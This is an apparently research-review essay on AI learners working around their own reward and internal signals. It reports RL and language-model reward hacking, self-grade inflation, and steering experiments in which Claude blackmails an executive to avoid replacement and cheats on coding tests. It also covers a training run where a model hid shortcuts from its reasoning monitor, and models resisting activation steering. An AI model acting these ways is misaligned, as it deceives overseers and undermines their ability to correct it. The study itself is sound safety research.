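The agents with the button earned less reward than they could have. An agent that never solves the task can earn at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer worked out good solutions for 200 DoorKey layouts, and on every layout, pressing the button once or twice and then solving the task earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7 on the same layouts. Their needs stayed close to zero throughout, but they opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent of training episodes. The comparison is a little unfair because Metoyer worked out the solutions using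 the whole grid, while the agents saw only a small area around them.

The signal helped when the agents couldn't reset it. In DoorKey with normalisation, 11 of 20 agents solved the task with the task reward alone, and all 20 solved it with slow-growing needs added. When the button was added too, only 1 solved it. In KeyCorridor, all 20 agents solved the task without any needs, so a signal they could reset was worse than no signal there too.

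### Failing to learn, not learning to press

These agents behaved almost at random, unlike the rats that pressed a lever for current. An agent choosing at random among seven actions would press the button on 14 per cent of steps. The agents with slow-growing needs pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent, and those with fast-growing needs on 19 to 27 per cent. Metoyer therefore avoids saying that PPO learned to tamper. PPO failed to learn the task, and its rate of pressing adjusted to how fast the needs grew.

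Metoyer's untested explanation is that an agent acting at random already presses often enough to collect nearly all the available relief. The presses may also obscure the reward for reaching the goal. Suppose an agent with slow-growing needs presses the button, then does nothing useful for 16 steps. Each need grows to 0.1 and *D* to 0.03. Another press gives a reward of 0.03 at once, while the matching loss was spread over the previous 16 steps. The gain and loss cancel out over the episode, but the learning algorithm keeps receiving small bursts of reward unrelated to the door.

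The training records fit this account. Half the agents with the button reached the goal within about 27,000 steps, presumably by luck. Of the 77 that reached it but failed in the end, only 7 had made measurable progress on the task before getting worse. So the button did not draw most of them away from a task they had already learned.

### A price on each press

Metoyer then charged the agents for pressing, using DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalisation.

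| Price per press | Solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full-length episode. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, it loses 0.91, only slightly more than the relief it can collect. With a penalty of 0.1, it loses 9.1, which gives PPO a much clearer signal to change the agent's behaviour. Even with the larger penalty, the agent learned more slowly than it did with no button.

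Because the needs grow back, the agent incurs this penalty at every press. The penalty is therefore closer to the recurring drawbacks of a medicine than to *k* in the toy calculation, which the learner loses only once. A penalty of 0.1 would be equivalent to *k* only if one press removed the needs for good.

The penalty for pressing the button could be small because an agent that plans well gains so little from pressing. In a simplified version of DoorKey, Metoyer calculated that a perfect planner gains only about 0.012 by pressing and stops once the penalty exceeds 0.0114. At a penalty of 0.01, it would press once and then solve the task. The trained agents kept pressing and mostly failed, so they were not weighing the penalty as the perfect planner does. PPO had to learn from experience that pressing led to bad results. The penalty was also part of the reward, and it worked only because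 the agents had no second button to cancel it.

### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of training and grouped them into 23 hypotheses. Nine of these failed. Several of the hypotheses concern farming, Metoyer's term for collecting the same reward repeatedly, for example by dropping the key and picking it up again. Farming appeared in DoorKey without the button when needs grew fast.

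| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula combining growth rate, discounting and bonus size predicts farming | Cutting its value from 0.76 to 0.28 left 7 of 10 agents farming, as before |
| Agents don't farm if each event pays only once | The scoring rule labelled all 10 as farmers, though replays showed them only prolonging episodes |
| Farming sets in because agents haven't yet found the goal | Starting them near the goal left 10 of 20 farming, compared with 9 of 20 |
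| Larger bonuses increase farming, and normalisation removes the effect | Without normalisation, no agent farmed at any bonus size |
| Needs that grow back speed up learning | Agents first solved the task after about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 when needs did not grow |
| Normalisation leads to more repeated pressing | Every agent pressed repeatedly with or without it |
| At a price of 0.1, agents keep pressing and fail | All 20 solved the task |
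| Farming also appears in KeyCorridor | No agent was still farming at the end of training |
| Agents partly learn the task before losing it | Only 7 of 77 did |

The farmers are further evidence that training can produce behaviour no sensible planner would choose. At the fastest growth rate, their reward from needs averaged between −1.5 and −1.3 an episode, because the other two needs stayed near their maximum while they used the key. But all these results come from two small tasks and one learning algorithm. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages PPO to act randomly, and that setting might matter a great deal for agents whose behaviour stayed nearly random.

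### Models that award their own grades

Metoyer's agents would have earned more by doing the task. In Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the learner loses nothing by neglecting it. A language model answers a question and then grades its own answer from 0 to 1. The experiment has three conditions:

- In Control, the model gives no grade, and its reward is an outside score for the answer.
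- In Honest, the model grades itself, but its reward is still the outside score.
- In Selfgrade, the model's own grade is its reward.

The model receives the same instructions in Honest and Selfgrade, so a difference between them should come from attaching reward to the grade. Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best policy whenever honest work can't earn full marks. If a model can expect at most 0.8 a round from honest work, each honest round earns it at least 0.2 less, on average, than awarding itself a 1.

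They trained two fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of PPO, and ran each training run for 500 rounds.

In Selfgrade, Llama's rewards for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its outside score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control. The average gap between the model's grade and the outside score reached 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews. The models overrated their summaries even in Honest, where they gained nothing by it and the gap was about 0.55. Attaching reward to the grade added roughly 0.37.

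The size of the gap for summaries depends partly on the scoring method. The experiment used ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary can score far below 1. A model that gave such a summary 0.75 would appear to be inflating the grade even if a human reader agreed with it. The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade is more trustworthy because both used the same scale.

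Learning to inflate grades did not always stop a model from learning the task. Mistral got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right in Selfgrade while still overrating its answers. But once a model gives every answer nearly full marks, good and bad answers earn about the same reward, so the model can no longer learn from the reward which answers are better.

### Later work on self-judgment

A model that can't write down its own reward may still learn to produce answers that it will approve of. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, then judge whether its answers were correct. Training favoured the answers it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. When training rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance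 did not rise in this way.

The answers themselves had become more persuasive. A copy of the judge from before training accepted 65 per cent of the original wrong answers in one sample and 89 per cent of the later ones. Models from other developers also accepted more of the later ones. Zhou found that telling the judge to recompute the answer barely helped, as it still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing the two reduced this to about 1 per cent. This method largely prevents the learner from working around the signal, whereas Metoyer's penalty only discourages it. However, the judge must be able to solve the problem itself, and in a test on programming tasks the method made the weakest judge worse.

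Other researchers have rewarded models for being certain or consistent, and how training fails depends on the reward formula. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares five such rewards and finds that training eventually collapses with all of them, however it is tuned. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer produces very short answers, because every added word lowers the probability. Averaging over the words instead encourages a model to pad its answers with repetitive text. Another common method rewards a model for giving the answer it gives most often. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model gives the same answer to every problem, and finds that collapse becomes more likely as the training set grows.

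Some models avoid these failures, at least during the experiments. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model specialised in mathematics trained stably on its own majority answers. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with Google's Gemma, acceptance rose in three of five runs but not in the other two. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that a small model judging its own open-ended answers learned nearly as well as it did with much larger outside judges. The size of the risk from a reachable signal therefore depends on the task, the model and chance.

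Designers can also reward a model for grading itself accurately, and *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) does this by comparing the model's grades with an outside judge's. But Tan, Lin and Motani (2026) warn in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a badly designed reward for accurate confidence can encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure of an answer, and its whole reward is 1 minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model earns 0.76 on average if it gives its best answer with a confidence of 0.6, but it earns 1 if it gives an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of 0.

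### Capture by training and capture by planning

Capture can happen in two ways. In capture by training, reward strengthens whatever produced it, including a button press or an inflated grade, even if the learner doesn't represent the signal. In capture by planning, the learner chooses an act because it predicts that the act will produce the signal. Capture by training is enough to explain the results of both main experiments. High grades earned more reward than low ones, so they became more common. Neither experiment shows a learner with a goal of its own reflecting on the signal and rejecting it.

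Using models that have had no training on the task helps only a little. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in simple grid worlds without telling them the aim. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward, and it noted the oscillation in its written reasoning. A Qwen3 model got a high score on a test of whether agents resist being switched off, but only because it mistook the off switch for an item to collect. We can't tell from the score what either model was trying to do. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on such tasks, the gap between the visible reward and the intended result grew.

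Researchers could rule out capture by training with an experiment that introduces the button late. They would train a learner without the button, let it find out what the button does without ever being rewarded for pressing it, and then freeze its parameters. If the learner then pressed the button at the first useful opportunity, earlier rewards for pressing could not be the reason. Brand's patient Charles did something similar when he disconnected the wire.

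A second test would change what the learner believes. Psychologists have done this with rats that press a lever for food. If the food later makes the rats ill in another setting, those that press because they expect food should press less when they return to the lever, while those that press from habit should carry on. Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about graders by training copies of a model on documents with opposite claims. They didn't put the claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. One could teach one copy of the learner that the button refills its reward and another that the button is disconnected. If the learner plans, the two copies should behave differently from the start.

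Larger models may already have what this kind of planning requires. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes training tasks that are easy to cheat on from others. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This suggests that thinking about the grader helped the model score well, but not that it would seize the reward if it could.

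Even a planned press of Metoyer's button would not show that the learner had rejected its signal, because the button both gives a reward and removes the needs. A better experiment would separate these effects with two buttons and give the learner a task it already cared about. One button would give a reward without helping with the task, and the other would give no reward but switch off a signal that interfered with the task. A learner that wanted reward should press the first, while one that wanted to do its task should press the second, as Charles in effect did.

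## Emotion-like signals inside language models

Language models also contain internal signals, but nobody wrote them, whereas the signals in Metoyer's agents came from a researcher's code. The models learn to predict human text, which is easier with some grasp of emotion because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion-like signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, and tested whether these signals affect its behaviour.

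### Finding the signals

A language model internally represents each piece of text it reads or writes as a long list of numbers, called its activity. Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average, which left what was distinctive about that emotion. They also removed patterns that vary in emotionally neutral text. This gave a direction for each emotion. The further the model's activity lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept of that emotion is present.

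These directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, versions of a user's message differed only in the dose of painkiller the user mentioned taking. The direction for "afraid" activated more strongly as the dose became life-threatening.

The same directions respond to the emotions of the user, a fictional character or the AI assistant. They mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a lasting record of a speaker's mood but found no convincing evidence of one. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model may use the earlier text to represent the sadness again when it becomes relevant.

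To test whether the directions influence behaviour, the team added them to or subtracted them from the model's activations while it was running, a method called activation steering. Unlike the steering signals in earlier sections, this is a temporary intervention by an experimenter.

The first test concerned preferences. The model chose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and the team used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points turns an even match into a 77 per cent chance of winning. The directions therefore help to cause the model's choices.

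### Desperation, calm and cheating

In a test of blackmail, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In a coding test, it had to write a program that could sum lists of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. The numbers in the test lists happened to be evenly spaced, so the model could pass with a formula that would give wrong answers for other lists. Passing a test without doing the real task is called reward hacking.

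| Change to the model's activity | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Desperation added | 72% | 100% |
| Desperation subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| Calm added | 0% | 0% |
| Calm subtracted | 66% | 100% |

Each change was 5 per cent of the typical size of the model's activity. In tests with larger changes on seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when desperation was weakest and about 70 per cent of the time when it was strongest.

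Adding the pleasant emotions "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users when it shouldn't have, while subtracting them made it harsher. When a user claimed to paint events before they happened, the unaltered model politely suggested it was a coincidence. The model with "loving" added told the user that they might have extraordinary intuition. So a designer who made the model calmer to prevent blackmail might also make it worse at correcting people.

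Other emotions affected blackmail in less obvious ways. Both happiness and sadness reduced it. A little anger increased it, but a lot of anger made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. Nervousness may therefore have restrained the model, much as guilt can restrain people.

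Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that strengthening the model's desperation signal sometimes made it cheat more, even while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. This differs from a frightened speaker who gives the talk anyway, because the signal still changed the model's behaviour.

The blackmail results come from an early version of the model, because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Artificially adding a direction may also have effects that the model's own desperation does not. But without intervention, versions of the scenario that produced more desperation tended to produce more blackmail, which suggests the effect isn't purely artificial.

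### Functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the model as having "functional emotions". They mean patterns of expression and behaviour like those of a person feeling an emotion, caused by internal representations of emotion concepts. The term leaves open whether the model feels anything. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares functional emotions to a laptop's memory, which stores and retrieves information without any experience of remembering.

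Even this limited use of the word is disputed. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the model's consistent, separate patterns fit poorly with evidence from people, whose brain activity varies a good deal from one instance of an emotion to the next. It adds that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and speed of decision, whereas the model's patterns change its output without doing this. These are good reasons not to equate the model's desperation with a person's, but they don't undermine the finding that desperation increases cheating.

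The origin of these patterns matters more than their name in judging whether a learner would work around its signals. The model learned them mostly from human text, and no designer installed them to steer it. Later training changed how readily they respond, making "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "spiteful" less active. Because the patterns are part of the learner, a language model's desperation, unlike a dieter's hunger, could change with further training, along with everything else the model has learned.

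The emotion study shows that an internal signal can drive a capable model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a model with its own goals would tolerate such a signal, because nobody told the model about the added activity or gave it a way to remove it. A model would have to notice a signal before it could deliberately work around it.

### Noticing an injected thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first posted by Anthropic in October 2025) tested whether models can notice changes to their own internal activity. Just asking a model about its internal state proves little, because it may invent a plausible answer. Lindsey therefore recorded the activity associated with a concept and added it during an unrelated conversation. The model was told that researchers might be injecting thoughts, and was asked whether it noticed one and what it was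 about. It had to answer before writing anything about the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own words.

Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought about 20 per cent of the time at the most favourable injection strength and network layer, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Knowledge Atlas' notes on the study. The released Claude models almost never reported a thought when Lindsey had injected nothing, but versions trained only to predict text did so much more often.

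Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best. But performance did not consistently rise with capability across the other models, and it depended on how Anthropic had trained them after pretraining. Later tests on large open models suggest that they often detect only that something is unusual, not what it is. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", whatever the researchers had injected.

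A permanent signal, built into a model from the start, might be harder for the model to notice than these injections. The injected concept stood out because it differed from the model's normal activity, but a permanent signal would be part of that activity. The model might then have to learn about the signal from documents or from its own behaviour, as people learned about evolution.

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that a model can mistake an injected signal for its own intention, in which case it would have no reason to resist the signal. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason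 for it.

Models have some control over their internal activity. When Lindsey told them to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence, the activity for that word was stronger than when they were told not to think about it. A learner would need this kind of control to suppress a signal from within, but suppressing an ordinary thought on request is probably much easier than suppressing one that an experimenter keeps adding.

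### Recovering from an unwanted push

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recover when researchers keep pushing them off topic. They asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while adding an unrelated concept to each model's internal activity at every step. They set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. They counted a recovery only if the model openly started again and then gave a better answer.

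In one test, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it toward the concept of body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The new answer still included an irrelevant law from optics, so the steering was still affecting the output.

| Model | Started again | Started again and improved |
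|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, told to stop if it went off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Four smaller models | 1.2% or less | Under 1% |

The models never restarted in 7,892 trials without a push, so restarting was not just a habit. The largest model recovered most often, but McKenzie and colleagues cannot tell whether its size, design or training was responsible. They also could not reliably count recoveries in which a model drifted back to the topic without saying so. The pushes had to be moderate, because weak ones had little effect and strong ones made the model repeat itself.

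Two more experiments help separate resistance from ordinary error correction. In the first, Llama-3.3-70B wrote off-topic openings under a push, and McKenzie and colleagues then had it continue them without the push.

| | With the push | Without the push |
|---|---|---|
| Started again | 2–3% | 7–13.5% |
| Improved after starting again | About 50% | About 95% |

The model corrected itself more often when it was not being steered, because steering made correction harder. Reading its own irrelevant words was enough to make it start over, so it did not need to detect the steering.

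In the second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant the model's continued writing was after 447 recoveries, while the push was still on. The score was 8.7 with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after a relevant passage that the model had written without a push, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. A relevant passage therefore accounts for about half the improvement, since a language model tends to continue with text similar to what came before. The other half remains unexplained. The correction may simply be more useful text to continue from, perhaps because it states what went wrong, or correcting itself may activate something in the model that counters the push.

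There is some evidence of an internal mechanism for self-correction. When the team switched off 26 features of the model's activity associated with self-correction, the recovery rate fell from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Switching off random features did not reduce it. But a mechanism for correcting errors, such as a spellchecker's, need not involve a goal that the system is defending.

If recovery did reflect a goal, it should depend on whether a push helps or hinders that goal. Researchers could test this by giving a model an impossible coding test and pushing it towards honesty in some trials and towards cheating in others, using pushes that left its writing equally fluent. A model that was only correcting errors would have little reason to resist either push. If it resisted only the push towards honesty, it would look more like it was protecting a goal. McKenzie and colleagues did not test such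 pushes, and they name honesty and harmful content as important cases for future work.

McKenzie and colleagues' results so far are closest to override, because the model returns to the question while the added activity stays in place. The experiment gave the model no way to disable that activity. The researchers warn that the ability to recover could protect a model from attackers but also interfere with a developer's safety measures, because the model cannot distinguish activity added by an attacker from activity added by a developer.

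They also tried to teach recovery to a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, by training it on examples of self-correction. After the training, it more often announced a mistake and started again, but its new attempts were no more likely to be better.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also remove the sign of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an earlier training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

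| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, judged by the words used | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A rough calculation suggests that the model was cheating more, though someone who read only its reasoning might have concluded that it was cheating much less. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

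In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, because training may favour shortcuts anyway if they earn reward.

Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and mentioning a shortcut reduces the reward by 0.8. A shortcut that the model mentions earns 0.2, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still earns 1. Taking the shortcut without mentioning it remains the best option however large the penalty is, as long as the shortcut itself goes unpunished. Byrnes's example of punishing only the lies that are discovered has the same structure.

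Reward may have strengthened reasoning that happened to leave out the incriminating words, as in capture by training. This could happen without the model understanding the penalty or planning to hide anything. The result is evidence about what a penalty selects for, but it doesn't show that the model knowingly evaded one.

This is only one small run, but Google is not the only company to have made the mistake that led to it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for making it more than once ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning). According to Google's report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning.

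Anthropic's summary of the emotion study similarly warns that training a model not to express desperation might leave the desperation in place and teach the model to conceal it. The study did not test this, but desperation already increased cheating in some cases without showing in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the internal direction for desperation instead, which doesn't depend on what the model writes. But penalising high readings could recreate the problem if the model learned to represent desperation in a way the monitor missed. Likewise, a designer who tried to install guilt by rewarding a model for expressing it might only teach the model to express it.

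## Proposals to build fixed drives into AI

Designers who don't trust training to produce guilt or care could try to build such a drive into the system. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, have each proposed a version of this. A third proposal, tested in simulations, gives software agents a simple form of guilt.

### LeCun's unchangeable cost module

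In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sketched an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Its cost module measures "discomfort" as a single number, which the agent tries to keep low over the long run.

Suppose a household robot built this way has to clear a table. One part, the actor, proposes a series of movements, and another, the world model, predicts the situation after each one. The cost module scores the predicted situations and adds up the scores. The robot adjusts the series until it can't lower the total any further, carries out the first movement or two, and plans again.

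The cost module has two parts, the critic and the intrinsic cost. The critic learns from experience to predict future discomfort, which saves the robot from simulating every consequence. The intrinsic cost, the steering signal in this design, computes present discomfort. LeCun suggests that it could respond to a low battery, dangerous heat or too much force on a joint. It could also make the robot enjoy human company and find human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans* lists violations of hard-coded rules as another possible trigger. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference should be able to change the intrinsic cost, because the agent's behaviour might otherwise drift.

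But the robot can change how much each drive counts. The intrinsic cost of a situation *s* is a weighted sum,

*IC*(*s*) = *u*₁*IC*₁(*s*) + *u*₂*IC*₂(*s*) + …

where each *IC*ᵢ is the discomfort from one drive and *u*ᵢ is its weight. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights to suit the task. The table shows how this could matter, using invented numbers for a robot that can work quickly or carefully near a nervous visitor.

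| | Quick plan | Careful plan |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort from delay | 2 | 5 |
| Discomfort from frightening the visitor | 6 | 0 |
| Total with both weights at 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Total with the weight on fright cut to 0.4 | 4.4 | 5 |

The robot chooses the quick plan whenever the weight on fright is below 0.5, even though neither drive has changed. Fixing that weight at 1 would not prevent this, because the configurator could get the same result by more than doubling the weight on delay. LeCun intends the weights to let an agent concentrate on one subgoal at a time, much as an animal stops looking for food when it sees a predator. The weights would let the agent work around the signal only if the configurator served goals that conflicted with the drives.

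In 2025 LeCun described the approach as "objective-driven AI", in which a system can act only to achieve the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. He called these "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. The two he considered essential were submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists simpler ones, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

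A strict guardrail would rule out the quick plan whatever the weights were, but its strength depends on how engineers define it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of research on agents that plan with predictions, points out that a limit on expected total cost restricts only the average. An agent limited to an average of 1 per run could have 99 harmless runs and one that scored 100.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build world models, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). He remains relaxed about the danger from AI. Speaking of recent incidents, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, he said the agents had done exactly what people asked and blamed the leaky sandboxes meant to contain them (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero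 concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton expects any capable AI agent to seek survival and more control, so he doubts that people can stay safe by dominating it. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He predicted that most such AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they would not want people to die (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*).

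Hinton developed this at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. He said that even an AI able to rewrite its own code should not want to delete the drive, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre que cuida de su bebé indefenso?* (2026). A mother whose baby is crying may wish she could sleep, but she would not want to lose her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer.

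The example separates a signal from the goal it serves. The same mother may wear earplugs on her partner's night to get up. She avoids the crying, but the baby is still looked after. Hinton needs an AI that, like her, cares about the welfare of the person in distress. An AI that merely found human distress unpleasant might block out the signs of it even when no one was helping.

The baby's control over its mother is also limited. A mother has her baby vaccinated even if it cries, because she cares more about its health than its wishes. An AI with her attitude might overrule people whenever it thought it knew better. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's related worry that a distorted form of care could spoil people and make them passive. On this view, good care helps its recipients become capable of caring and of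 leading engaged lives themselves.

Hinton has not explained how to build the drive. When someone asked him in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really", according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026). IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) still described it as a theoretical idea with no demonstrated method.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* is an initial attempt to build such a drive. Its network learns to care, and after that its own reward can no longer change the care. The drive therefore functions like an instinct, but it is learned. LeCun would fix the drive before any learning, when the system has no concept of a person. Fixing it later lets the drive use concepts the system has learned, but someone then has to judge when the care is good enough to freeze.

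### Guilt in simple software agents

In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) asked when guilt can persist among agents that could save points by doing without it. Pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player can cooperate, which loses it 1 point and gives its partner *b* points, or defect, which changes neither score. A player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but two players who both cooperate score higher than two who both defect.

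Guilt in this model is a penalty an agent subtracts from its own score after defecting. Two of the six strategies, always cooperating and always defecting, involve no guilt. Agents with the other four begin by defecting. Some of them cooperate once they have felt guilty, while others take the penalty and keep defecting. Some feel guilty whatever their partner does. Others have what Cimpeanu and colleagues call social guilt, which they feel only if the partner also feels guilty about defecting. Social guilt protects an agent from partners who would exploit its remorse, but the agent loses extra points to find out what its partner feels.

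After playing, each agent picks a random neighbour and may copy its strategy. It is more likely to copy a neighbour that scored better, so guilt spreads if guilty agents do well.

Cimpeanu and colleagues derived the conditions under which agents that feel social guilt and then reform have the advantage in an evenly mixed group. To beat agents that always defect without guilt, they need

*γ* + 11*γ*ₛ < 9(*b* − 1)

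where *γ* is the guilt penalty and *γ*ₛ is the cost of checking on the partner. To beat agents that feel guilty but keep defecting, they need *γ* to be greater than 1 + *γ*ₛ/9. If *b* is 2 and checking costs 0.1, the penalty has to be between about 1.01 and 7.9. If checking costs 0.72 or more, no penalty meets both conditions. So guilt has to hurt more than cooperating does, and it has to be cheap to tell whether others feel it.

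Even when these conditions are met, guilt may not last, depending on which agents play each other. If everyone plays everyone, agents with social guilt can lose out to agents that feel guilty without checking, because checking lowers an agent's payoff. Those agents then lose to plain defectors, which in turn lose to agents with social guilt.

| Who plays whom | Social guilt | Guilt without checking |
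|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, everyone with everyone | Persists if checking is cheap, most often at a penalty near 1 | Does not persist |
| 900 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours | With *b* = 2 and cheap checking, dominates at penalties from about 1 to 8 | Sometimes survives at middling penalties |
| 1,000 agents in a network with a few well-connected hubs | With *b* = 2, similar to the grid | With *b* = 4, becomes common |

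On the grid and in the network, similar agents form clusters and mostly meet each other, which shelters them from defectors.

The guilt in these simulations isn't fixed, because an agent can lose it by copying a neighbour. The agents also don't reason about guilt or decide whether to keep it. The study supports Robert Frank's argument that guilt can benefit those who feel it on balance, provided others can recognise it. None of the six strategies allows an agent to fake guilt. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who was not involved in the study, told Science News in *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* that "it's basically free" for a present-day chatbot to say sorry, and that a misaligned AI might feign remorse and then offend again.

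### Aversions that leave the goal in place

When designers forbid a planner's best plan, it tends to switch to a similar one that is still allowed, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose a program that bids for building contracts finds that its best plan, worth 100, is to bribe an official. If its designers forbid bribes, the next plan, worth 99, may be to hire the official's brother as a consultant, while the best honest plan is worth 60. Each new rule leads the program to another plan that works for much the same reason. To prevent this, the designers would have to think of every such plan in advance, and a capable planner will find some that they missed.

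Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute extended this argument from acts to thoughts in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). The AI he imagines doesn't set out to deceive anyone. Its training has made it drop thoughts that look deceptive, but has also made it good at getting past obstacles in general.

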